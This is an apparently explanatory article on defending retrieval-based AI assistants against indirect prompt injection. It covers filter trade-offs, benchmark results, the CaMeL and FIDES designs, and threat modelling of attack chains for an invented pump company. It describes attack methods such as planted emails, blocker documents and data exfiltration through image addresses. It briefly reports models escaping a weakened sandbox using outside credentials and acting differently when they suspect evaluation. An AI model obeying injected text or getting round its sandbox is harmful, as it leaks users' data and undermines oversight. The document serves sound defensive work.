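Many systems also pass retrieved text through a filter that checks for injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past many published defences. Even when a filter detects an injection, the operator has to choose what the system does next, and each option gives an attacker some advantage.

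The cautious choice is to withhold the whole answer. This stops a leak that depends on the detected passage, but it also causes refusals without any attack. If the filter wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine passages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that an ordinary question gets no answer is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With five passages and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 5% of ordinary questions go unanswered. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 23% do.

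An attacker can cause the same refusal deliberately by planting a document on the subject they want to suppress and filling it with text that the filter is sure to flag. They don't need to disguise the text, and this blocker document works even if the model would have ignored the text. A more sensitive filter makes the attack more reliable.

If the system drops only the flagged passage, it can still answer from the other four. The attacker then has a reason to make genuine documents look suspicious. He may be unable to edit the refund policy but able to reply to a support ticket that states the refund limit, or comment on a shared page. If the system stores his text in the same chunk as the genuine text, the filter removes both.

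This could be the first link of a chain. Eve's plain false report failed on Copilot because Alice's report appeared beside it. If an attacker can get the genuine report dropped, the false one may be the only one left, and because it contains no instruction, the filter has nothing to flag. No published test seems to have tried this combination, so its success rate is unknown.

There is also a middle course, in which the system keeps the passage but switches off tools and outside links for that question.

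| Response to a flagged passage | Effect on a data theft that the filter detects | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the whole answer | Stops it | Denial of any question that retrieves his document |
| Drop the passage | Stops it | Removal of genuine text that he can make look suspicious |
| Keep the passage, switch off tools and links | Removes the exit | Influence over the answer, and loss of tools for that question |

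Whether an assistant should withhold answers depends on what it can reach. An assistant that only answers questions about public product manuals has little to leak, so withholding answers would do its users more harm than good. If the assistant can read salary files and send mail, an occasional refusal does less harm than a theft. In both cases, the operator can reduce how much genuine text the filter removes by splitting chunks wherever the author changes. The filter can then discard a stranger's comment and keep the page it was attached to.

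### How often current models obey injected text

Text that passes the filter works as an attack only if the model follows it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft's defences include hardened operator prompts, the Prompt Shields filter and spotlighting, which marks retrieved text as data.

The best comparative figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in indirect injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that involved government institutes in Britain and the United States and several AI developers. Contestants had to take over an agent without the user noticing. 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

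Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of attacks from these competitions, and developers publish their results on it. The first six rows of the table give figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
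|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The two developers report different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tests cannot have been identical, and Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. OpenAI's version used 1,810 attacks from competitions held no later than April 2026. Astra came out in September, so the attackers could not study it, and someone who could might write more effective attacks.

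The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send fifteen emails as easily as one. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 5, *p* was 0.2%, which would give 3.0% after 15 attempts. The reported figure is lower, at 2.0%, probably because the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios where the attack works repeatedly. VentureBeat reports a more extreme case from February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. All 200 attempts failed against the same model in a restricted coding environment.

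Results for one model also vary with the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's browser test, according to VentureBeat, the rate was 31.5% per attempt without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%.

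OpenAI also tests with an automated attacker, a model that learned to find injections through self-play (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Astra resisted 99.79% of its indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the figure may overstate how well Astra resists other methods of attack. In a separate test, OpenAI left instructions on a simulated message board urging the model to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

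Newer models seem to have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cites independent figures from Gray Swan's public tracker, where attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% on Gemini 4 Carbon, but 64.7% on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The article does not give the number of attempts or the type of attacker, so these rates do not belong in the same table as the other results. They still show that an operator's choice of model can matter more than most filters.

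The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to include any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate contradicts that, unless the two count success differently. PromptArmor tests long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, which are closer than short scenarios to a company assistant's work.

Laboratory rates may also make models look better than they would in real use if the models can detect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

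Nearly all these tests count harmful actions, such as theft, destruction of data or unauthorised payments, but not false figures or unnecessary refusals.

### Separating the plan from the documents

An operator can also assume that the model will sometimes obey injected instructions, and limit what it can do. Removing a tool stops every injection that needs it. If users want to keep the tool, the assistant can ask for approval before it acts. OpenAI gave its models a written policy on when to ask and tested them on office tasks with ambiguous instructions but no attacker. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's data leaks stayed at about 4.5%.

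A policy in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and an attacker may inject an instruction to ignore it. Models also sometimes exceed their limits unprompted. Help Net Security reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Quarkslab's attack on its mock medical assistant stopped working only when the tool itself checked who was logged in.

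CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies that principle to the whole assistant. It assumes that any model that reads a hostile document may follow its instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classifies CaMeL as a Dual LLM design, in which one language model makes the plan and another reads the untrusted text. Suppose the shop employee asks her assistant to find the refund limit in the policy folder and email it to Bob.

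1. The planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program that searches the folder, extracts the limit and emails it to Bob.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the files, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the limit and returns it in the form that the program expects, such as a sum of money.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may read it.
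5. Before sending the email, the software compares these records with the operator's rules. If the rules forbid the message, it stops or asks the employee.

An instruction in the courier firm's file to send customer data elsewhere may influence the reading model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends customer data. The design is weaker if the employee asks the assistant to email the limit to an address given in the file, because the attacker can then supply the address. The software would still record that the address came from an outside document, and a rule could block the email for that reason.

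The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with attacks planted in the data. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this drop as comparatively modest and CaMeL's security as substantially better than that of three simpler defences: choosing the tools in advance, spotlighting, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.

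CaMeL's guarantee is limited to what its rules cover. Loose rules give little protection at step 5, while strict rules produce many approval requests, which employees may start to accept without reading.

### Labelling data and blocking its way out

FIDES, a Microsoft design, concentrates on where data may go. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that it attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. When the assistant combines data, the result takes the lower integrity and the stricter confidentiality. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then

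*R*(*x* combined with *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

Suppose Alice, Bob and the director may read a sales report, and the director and a customer may read an email the customer wrote, so only the director may read a summary of both. If the email instructs the assistant to send the customer that summary, the software checks the recipient against the summary's label and refuses. It refuses however persuasive the email is, so there is no success rate to measure for attacks its rules cover.

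If the planning model read every document, a single untrusted email would cause its later decisions to be labelled untrusted. A rule that only trusted decisions may send mail would then block the message the director had asked for. An attacker could use this to disable the assistant's tools. FIDES therefore puts the output of outside tools into variables, which the planning model can pass on without reading, so its decisions remain trusted.

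Information-flow rules reduce the number of tasks an agent completes when the next action depends on what a document contains. An agent can carry out "Forward this invoice to accounts" without reading the invoice, but "Do whatever the supplier's email asks" lets a stranger choose the agent's actions, which the rules are meant to prevent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, tests it on AgentDojo and separates tasks that depend on data in this way from tasks that do not. The loss in completed tasks depends on how many data-dependent tasks a company has and how strict its rules are, so CaMeL's figure of one in twelve can't be assumed to apply to FIDES.

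A rule of this kind would have stopped EchoLeak only if the operator had treated loading an image as sending a message. The operator would also have had to check who finally received the data, because Teams belonged to Microsoft and might have counted as an internal recipient, as it did on the list of permitted domains. A broader rule that no web address in an answer may contain internal data would have stopped the image whichever server carried it. It would also cover some of ReLeak's replacement exits, but not sandboxed code that opens its own connection, unless the sandbox enforces the labels too.

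### When the assistant only answers

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES stops a planted document from falsifying or blocking an answer that the assistant merely displays. CaMeL's developers exclude such attacks from its aims. In the refund example, the reading model can return the courier firm's false limit in the form the program requires, and no rule forbids it. It can also return a finding that the files contain no limit, which leaves the employee without an answer. FIDES would label the courier's text as untrusted, but its rules govern tool calls, and displaying text doesn't require one.

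An operator could extend the rules to the display and allow only trusted text in answers. That would stop the false limit, but it would also block every legitimate answer based on an outside document. A less strict rule would display the label, so the employee sees that the limit comes from a courier's upload. The label no longer helps once she has pasted the figure into the staff handbook, unless the system copies the old label to the new file.

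To choose the right figure, the assistant needs a rule for which source has authority on the subject. The company could specify that the assistant may use only finance department files to answer questions about refund limits. The assistant would then ignore the courier's file, however high it ranked in the search. Such a rule would have few drawbacks for a subject with one clear owner, but most questions that employees ask have no such owner, so the assistant would still have to weigh the documents it finds for those.

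## Modelling threats that work only in combination

A company choosing among these defences first needs to know which chains its own assistant makes possible. Marlow Pumps, an invented company with 300 employees, makes and repairs water pumps. Its assistant answers staff questions from the shared drive and from the service mailbox, to which anyone can write. A security review might produce the following list:

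- Outside email enters the index without review.
- The content filter withholds the whole answer if it flags one passage.
- Deleted files stay in the index until the next night.
- The page that displays answers may load images from outside addresses.

If the reviewers rank these findings one at a time, none looks urgent. The image problem, for example, matters only if an outsider can influence an answer. Outsiders can do this by sending email, but the list has no place to record the connection. Checking every pair by hand soon becomes impractical, since 20 findings make 380 ordered pairs, and some chains involve more than two findings.

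### What the public catalogues cover

The best-known catalogue of threats to language-model applications is the Top 10 published by OWASP, a software security foundation. It has separate entries for prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and improper handling of output. EchoLeak involved all three, and a team that assesses the entries one at a time could miss that they connect. In *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) write that OWASP's list also does not model the stages of a retrieval system.

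MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against machine learning in general. An analyst can use it to name the steps of a chain, but according to Nouyep and colleagues it does not model retrieval stages or show which techniques apply to a particular set-up. ATLAS and similar catalogues are also hard to use together. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared ATLAS with the lists from OWASP and the US standards institute NIST, and found that the three share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

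CVSS, the scoring system for vulnerabilities, allows for combinations. The *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) each have a section on vulnerability chaining, and version 4.0 distinguishes the vulnerable system from other systems affected afterwards. But the NVD base scores that most administrators see rate each vulnerability by itself, and the NVD leaves each organisation to adjust them to its own circumstances. Marlow's four findings would probably have no published score, because they are mostly configuration choices.

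Nouyep and colleagues tried to connect the entries. They built a catalogue of 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 countermeasures from 43 publications. For each attack, the catalogue links the part of the system an attacker can reach to the weakness he exploits and the resulting loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A company can filter the risks by six properties of its system, such as where its documents come from and whether the assistant keeps a memory of conversations.

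Marlow's assistant handles only text, accepts outside documents, runs on the internal network with a cloud-hosted model, has no memory and takes no actions. For this system, the published rules remove six of the 41 risks and raise the severity of three others. The remaining 35 are still a long list. The rules remove even fewer in Nouyep and colleagues' own example, an online shop with image search, where 40 remain.

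The catalogue only partly covers Marlow's problems. None of the six properties describes how soon the index is updated after a deletion. Only one risk concerns availability alone, compared with 20 for integrity and 17 for confidentiality, and the catalogue lists no countermeasure for it. This probably reflects what researchers publish more than what companies experience.

Nouyep and colleagues also acknowledge that they model attacks individually, so an injection followed by data theft does not appear as a sequence. Their "causal chain" links each attack only to the damage it causes. One person extracted the entries, and nobody has yet tested the catalogue on a production system.

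### STRIDE and the data-flow diagram

Threat modelling starts from the company's own system instead of a public list. The usual first step is a data-flow diagram, which shows external parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. For Marlow, the diagram would include the following stores:

| Store | Main asset | Who can write to it | Copies the assistant may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales folder | Contract prices | Sales staff | Index, saved answers |
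| Service folder | Repair instructions | Engineers, a contract workshop | Index, saved answers |
| Service mailbox | Customers' messages | Anyone | Index, saved answers |
| Notes folder | Answers that staff have saved | Every employee | Index |

A nightly backup holds all four folders and the index. Staff also depend on the retrieval system to answer their questions, so its availability is an asset alongside the stored data.

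The analyst then marks the trust boundaries. A stranger's email crosses one when it enters the index, and another when it enters a prompt the assistant assembles using an employee's access. The answer crosses a boundary when the browser displays it and requests any images in it. If the employee saves the answer in the notes folder, text that may have come from a stranger is then stored under her name.

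STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, gives the analyst six kinds of threat to look for in each part of the diagram:

| Category | Meaning | Example at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An email claims to come from the head of service |
| Tampering | Changing data without the right to | An outsider's text alters a repair instruction in an answer |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Nobody can establish who supplied a price in a saved answer |
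| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | An answer contains a deleted price list |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | One flagged email blocks answers about a pump |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | An outsider's text uses an employee's access |

STRIDE is good at finding individual links in a chain because the analyst examines each boundary in turn. But it does not require the analyst to check whether the result of an attack at one boundary is the precondition for an attack at another.

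Methods of this kind also missed some of the links in a trial on a real system. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, screened 337 publications, chose three methods adapted to AI, and applied them to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows, so it was about as complex as Marlow's would be.

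All three methods identified disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data and resource exhaustion. Only two identified prompt injection, although the system reads email from outside. None identified improper output handling or excessive agency (giving the model more freedom to act than it needs). A team that relied on these methods could therefore have found how a hostile email enters the system, but not how data leaks through an unsafe web page. The methods treated denial of service only as an overload of computing power, so they would have missed a system that runs at full speed but refuses to answer.

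The comparison covers only one system, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues counted categories of threat rather than chains. Seven members of the company's team also rated the methods from a written report, without having used them. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three with a software tool. To adopt such a method, the team wanted templates, short training, clear ownership and a connection to its existing ticket system.

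In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) adapted the six STRIDE categories to machine learning and tested the result on a chatbot built with Llama-3-8b, a small open model. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five groups and ran each three times. Without defences, 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put labels around the retrieved text, the success rate fell to 15% overall, and from 75% to 10% for indirect injection.

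Each group had only 30 runs, and the three runs of each prompt are not independent. The published rates must be rounded, since 75% of 30 is not a whole number. An attacker who knew about the labels could have written new prompts. The test also measured only whether the model complied with an attack, which is one link in the chain.

The adapted categories would not help Marlow with its other problems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz define denial of service as resource exhaustion, and information disclosure as the recovery of training data from a model. Neither definition covers a blocked answer about a pump or a deleted price list that resurfaces. An analyst can include both problems under the original six categories.

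### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to model how individual steps combine into an attack. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways to reach it underneath. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting the safe open, learning the combination or arranging for a faulty installation. An OR node joins these alternatives. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers, so an AND node joins those two steps.

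For the theft of Marlow's contract prices, part of the tree would look like this:

- An outsider obtains contract prices (OR)
  - An employee sends them to him by mistake
  - The assistant sends them to him (AND)
    - His email enters the index
    - An employee's question retrieves it
    - The model obeys it
    - The data has a way out (OR)
      - The answer page loads an image from his server
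      - The employee clicks a link to his server

The analyst assigns a value to each step at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. An AND node is possible only if every step below it is possible, and an OR node is possible if at least one is. If the values are costs, the attacker pays for every step under an AND node but only for the cheapest step under an OR node. If the values are probabilities and the steps are independent, the analyst multiplies them at an AND node.

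A tree also shows what a countermeasure would achieve. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten him for that amount instead. Similarly, if Marlow blocks images but leaves links active, the outsider can still get data out, but only if the employee clicks a link.

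Trees do not show time well. An AND node requires all its steps, but it does not specify their order or how long each result lasts. For example, a deleted file is useful to an attacker only while the index still holds it. Steps can also depend on each other, in which case simply multiplying their individual probabilities is wrong. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, describes a second family based on Bayesian networks, in which the probability of one step can depend on the outcome of others. Marlow can manage without a Bayesian network if it calculates the dependent steps separately.

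Drawing attack trees by hand is slow, and Schneier suggests passing a draft between colleagues, possibly over several months. *ThreatForest* (2026) proposes AI agents that generate the trees and map them to catalogues of techniques. Somebody at Marlow would still have to check whether the answer page loads external images.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain puts the steps of an attack in order. Brodt and colleagues, whose team includes Schneier, use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malicious software, and in early 2026 they divided such attacks into seven stages:

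1. Initial access: the hostile text enters the model's prompt.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out which files and tools are within reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives beyond one answer.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions to the affected system.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users or systems.
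7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what he wanted, such as stolen data.

An attacker can skip, merge or reorder most of these stages. Command and control is an exception because it requires persistence and an assistant that fetches text from the internet. Brodt and colleagues present the kill chain as a tool for thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy".

The paper classifies 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Three had two stages, eleven had three, thirteen had four and nine had five. That makes 22 with at least four stages, though the paper's summary gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. The share with at least four stages rose from none of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. Most were demonstrations by researchers, so the increase may reflect what researchers were trying to build more than what criminals did.

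The number of stages in an attack is also a poor measure of its difficulty. For EchoLeak, Brodt and colleagues count the automatic mixing of outside and internal text as privilege escalation, and the email's presence in a searchable mailbox as persistence. Both are ordinary features of a RAG system that reads email, so an attacker may get these two of EchoLeak's four stages without extra effort.

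Persistence is the most useful stage for Marlow because it concerns how long each result lasts. Brodt and colleagues distinguish text in a document, which has an effect only when a question retrieves it, from text in an assistant's long-term memory, which affects every later conversation. Marlow's assistant has no long-term memory, so a hostile email can affect only the questions that retrieve it. That limit would no longer hold if the company switched on long-term memory.

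The kill chain suits data theft better than Marlow's other two problems. Brodt and colleagues discuss outcomes including theft, fraud, physical effects and running an attacker's code. One incident in their table ended in denial of service, but they do not discuss refused answers or deleted content that resurfaces, so a team has to add those itself.

### Marlow's links

The team can now use the diagram, the tree and the stages to write each link in one row. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, divides a system into the documents available to it, the part that selects them and the model that uses them. The rows for entry, retrieval and obedience follow that division. The other rows come from Marlow's diagram, and the times are invented.

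| Link | Precondition | Result | Time needed | Detection | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An outsider knows the service address, and the mail filter passes his message | His text is in the index | 10 minutes | Mail log | Mail administrator |
| Retrieval | The text is in the index, and someone asks about its subject | The text is in an employee's prompt | Hours to days | Log of retrieved passages | Search team |
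| Obedience | The text is in the prompt | The outsider controls part of the answer | Seconds | Injection filter | Assistant's manager |
| Blocking | The prompt contains a passage that the filter flags | The employee gets no answer | Seconds | Refusals per subject | Assistant's manager |
| Lag | Someone deletes a file that the index still holds | The deleted text can still affect answers | Lasts up to 24 hours | Comparison of index and drive | Search team |
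| Saving | An employee puts an answer in the notes folder | The text is in a new file with new readers | Searchable after 10 minutes | Label on saved answers | Records manager |
| Exit | The answer contains an outside address, and the page requests it | Data reaches the outsider's server | Seconds | Web traffic log | Web team |

To find chains, the team compares each link's result with the other links' preconditions. "His text is in the index" satisfies part of the precondition for retrieval. "The text is in the prompt" satisfies the precondition for obedience, and also the one for blocking if the filter flags the text. The team continues until it reaches a result that would hurt the company. With seven links, it can do this in a spreadsheet.

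The detection column shows where an attack could pass unnoticed. If Marlow keeps no log of retrieved passages, the mail administrator can see that a strange email arrived and the web team can see a request to an unknown server, but nobody can connect the two.

### Three chains

In the chain that ends in a denied answer, a planted text enters the system, is retrieved and triggers the filter. For example, a supplier that has sold Marlow faulty seals might want to keep Marlow's engineers from finding the complaints. The supplier emails the service mailbox about the seals and includes text that the filter is sure to flag. When an engineer asks about seal failures, the system retrieves the email and withholds the answer.

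This chain works even if the model does not obey the email. If the email enters the index with probability 0.9, the system retrieves it with probability 0.97 and the filter flags it with probability 0.95, the chance that the engineer gets no answer is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. Later questions about the seals will probably fail too until someone removes the email. Marlow could break the chain by dropping only the flagged passage instead of withholding the whole answer, if it accepts the risk of dropping genuine passages too.

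The chain that brings back deleted content can occur without an attacker. A sales manager saves a draft price list in a folder open to all staff, notices the mistake and deletes the file at 10:00. The file stays in the index until 02:00 the next morning. Before then, a colleague asks about prices, receives figures from the draft and saves the answer in the notes folder. The nightly run removes the draft, but the saved answer is now in the index as a new document.

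If staff ask a relevant question every four hours on average, the draft affects an expected two questions in the remaining eight working hours. If they save a quarter of the answers, the expected number of saved copies is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. If the index dropped deleted files within 10 minutes, the chance would be about 1%. The 1% figure does not apply if a colleague hears about the mistake and asks at once.

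The chain that ends in data theft has four steps. An outsider's email enters the system, which retrieves it into the prompt of an employee who is allowed to see the contract prices. The model follows instructions in the email and puts some of the prices into an image address. The answer page then requests the image from the outsider's server, which sends those prices to the outsider.

Each of the other chains can make this theft easier. If engineers complain about refusals often enough, the assistant's manager may switch the filter off, and the model will then obey more hostile emails. The saved price list sits in a folder that every employee can open. The outsider previously needed his email to reach someone in sales, but now a question from any employee might work. If separate people reviewed the refusals, the deletions and the theft, they would probably miss both effects.

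### How likely the theft is

Marlow's team gives the four links of the theft these invented probabilities:

- Acceptance, *a* = 0.9: the company's settings let the outsider's email into the index.
- Retrieval, *r* = 0.97: an employee's question retrieves the email.
- Obedience, *o* = 0.3: the model follows the instruction and includes the data.
- Exit, *e* = 0.5: the answer page has at least one way to send data out.

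For one email, the chance of theft is

*a* × *r* × *o* × *e* = 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.13

or 13%. An outsider who sends 20 emails should do better. If every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰, or 94%.

That calculation is wrong, because it lets the outsider try his luck with Marlow's settings 20 times. The answer page either has an open exit or does not, and the twentieth email will find it in the same state as the first. The same applies to acceptance if it depends on whether the company indexes mail from strangers. Only retrieval and obedience vary from one attempt to the next. For *n* attempts, the chance is therefore

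*P* = *a* × *e* × [1 − (1 − *r* × *o*)ⁿ]

With 20 attempts the bracket is almost exactly 1, so *P* is about 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The difference also changes which defence looks best:

| Change | One attempt | 20 attempts, all treated as independent | 20 attempts, with acceptance and exit fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 94% | 45% |
| Obedience cut from 0.3 to 0.03 | 1.3% | 23% | 20% |
| Chance of an open exit cut from 0.5 to 0.05 | 1.3% | 23% | 4.5% |

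Closing exits leaves less than a quarter of the risk that remains after an equal improvement in the model's resistance. A team that looked only at single attempts, or treated all attempts as independent, would rate the two improvements as equally good. The gap grows if the outsider keeps trying. After 200 attempts, the chance of theft is back to 45% with the more resistant model, but still 4.5% with the better-protected page.

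Obedience is the hardest of the four values to estimate. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured 75% for indirect injection on their undefended chatbot, whereas Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted to two public competitions succeeded. Neither figure applies directly to Marlow, because the chatbot used a small model and an attacker will reuse the few competition entries that worked. For the best current models, published tests suggest values well below 0.03. If obedience were 0.002, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 1.7% chance of theft. Sending 1,000 would raise the chance to 39% if each email reached an employee's prompt as often as before, but Marlow's mail administrator would have a good chance of noticing that many hostile emails.

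Whether the model obeys a given email may also be partly fixed. If the outsider sends the same email 20 times and the model reacts the same way each time, the repeats barely raise his chance above 14%. The more he varies the wording, the closer his chance gets to 45%.

The 45% mostly reflects two facts the team doesn't know about its own system, not the share of such campaigns against Marlow that would succeed. If the team checks the answer page and finds an open exit, the estimate rises to 90%. If it finds none, the estimate falls, but not to zero, because a check can miss an unusual route, as Microsoft's link filter did in EchoLeak. Marlow can therefore learn more about its risk from an afternoon checking the page than from weeks of testing the model.

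### Turning the model into tests

Several values in the link table are guesses or come from a vendor's manual, and Marlow can replace them with measurements. Deleted text lasted at most about three minutes on Copilot in 2024, but another product's index may keep it longer. The team can extend the invented-name test for deletions to its other links. The test uses two dummy accounts, A and B, and a separate marked file for each change, so that one result cannot hide another.

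1. The team saves three marked files in a folder that both accounts can open, then asks about each invented name every 10 minutes until the answers include it.
2. It withdraws account B's access to one file and keeps asking from both accounts. Account A serves as a control. If both accounts lose the text at the same moment, the system may have dropped the file altogether, and the test has not measured the change in permissions.
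3. It deletes another file and records when the last answer from its text appears.
4. It saves an answer about the remaining file in the notes folder, waits until the index includes the note and deletes the original. If the name still appears after the index has dropped the original, the saved answer has outlived its source.
5. It sends a marked email to the service mailbox from an outside account and records whether the text reaches staff answers.
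6. It has a test answer request an image from a server that Marlow owns and checks whether the request arrives.

Asking every 10 minutes measures the delay only to within 10 minutes. The model may also leave the marked text out of an answer by chance, even though the index still holds it. If it normally mentions the name in 80% of answers, three answers in a row will omit it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). A log of retrieved passages avoids this problem, but the team should still check the answers because cached text may not appear in the log.

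Testing whether the model obeys instructions in a document takes many more trials. The team can put a harmless request in a marked document, such as one to add an invented word to the answer, and count how often the model complies. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, the team would need about 100 such requests, varied in wording, and the model would have to ignore them all. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of request the team thought of. The test may also overstate the danger, because a model may add a harmless word more readily than it would reveal a price.

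Marlow can leave some markers in place permanently. Brodt and colleagues recommend canary tokens, which are unique pieces of text placed in sensitive files that trigger an alarm when someone reads them or sends them out. For example, Marlow could add an invented customer to the price list. Brodt and colleagues consider the tokens cheap to run and invisible to users. However, a token triggers the alarm only after someone has reached the data.

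### Who acts on a failure

A delay is a failure only if it exceeds a limit that the company has set beforehand. Marlow's first round of tests might produce these invented results:

| Change | Limit | Result | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file added | 1 hour | Appears after 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Access withdrawn from account B | 10 minutes | B gets the text for 16 hours | Search team |
| File deleted | 1 hour | Text appears for 16 hours | Search team |
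| Original deleted after someone saved an answer | 1 day | Text still appears after a week | Records manager |
| Outside email sent | Never in answers about prices | Appears after 10 minutes | Mail administrator and search team |
| Image address in a test answer | No request | Request arrives at once | Web team |

The web team should act first, because it can switch off outside images the same day, and closing that exit reduces the chance of theft the most. The search team may need weeks to change the nightly run. Until then, it can remove files from the index by hand when someone reports a mistake, and check the sales folder's current permissions at the source. The records manager can keep the notes folder out of the index until saved answers are labelled with their sources.

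The staff in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' survey wanted results in their ticket system, which is a sensible place to record each failure. But if each ticket covers only one step of a chain, the web team may block images and close its ticket without anyone remembering that the employee can still click a link. Marlow should therefore also name one person for each chain to repeat the whole sequence after a repair and check the alternatives in the attack tree.

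The same person can settle conflicts between link owners. The assistant's manager may want a less sensitive filter because engineers complain about refusals, while the web team relies on that filter to keep hostile text out of answers. Neither is wrong about their own link. Marlow can probably loosen the filter safely if the exit is closed, but if it is open, the refusals do less harm than a looser filter would.

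### When to redo the model

Some changes alter only a value in the table. A new language model changes obedience, and a different indexing schedule changes the lag. For attack trees, Schneier advises recalculating with the new value to see how it affects the goal. Marlow can do the same after repeating the relevant test. It should also repeat the tests at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, because a cloud provider may change the model or the index without telling its customers. The search team should run the deletion test whenever it restores a backup.

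Other changes add a row or a boundary, so the team has to search for chains again. Examples are letting a new group of people write to an indexed folder, or giving the assistant a memory, a new source of documents or a new capability. A newly disclosed attack on a similar product is also a reason to search again if it uses a step that isn't in Marlow's table.

Suppose Marlow has closed its answer page and reduced the chance of an open exit to 0.05. The sales department then asks for an assistant that can send email without approval. The model, the filter and the answer page stay the same, so tests of those parts would show no change. But the outsider no longer needs the page, because a hostile email can direct the assistant to write to him. With the original values for the other links, the chance of theft after 20 attempts rises from 4.5% to about 90%.
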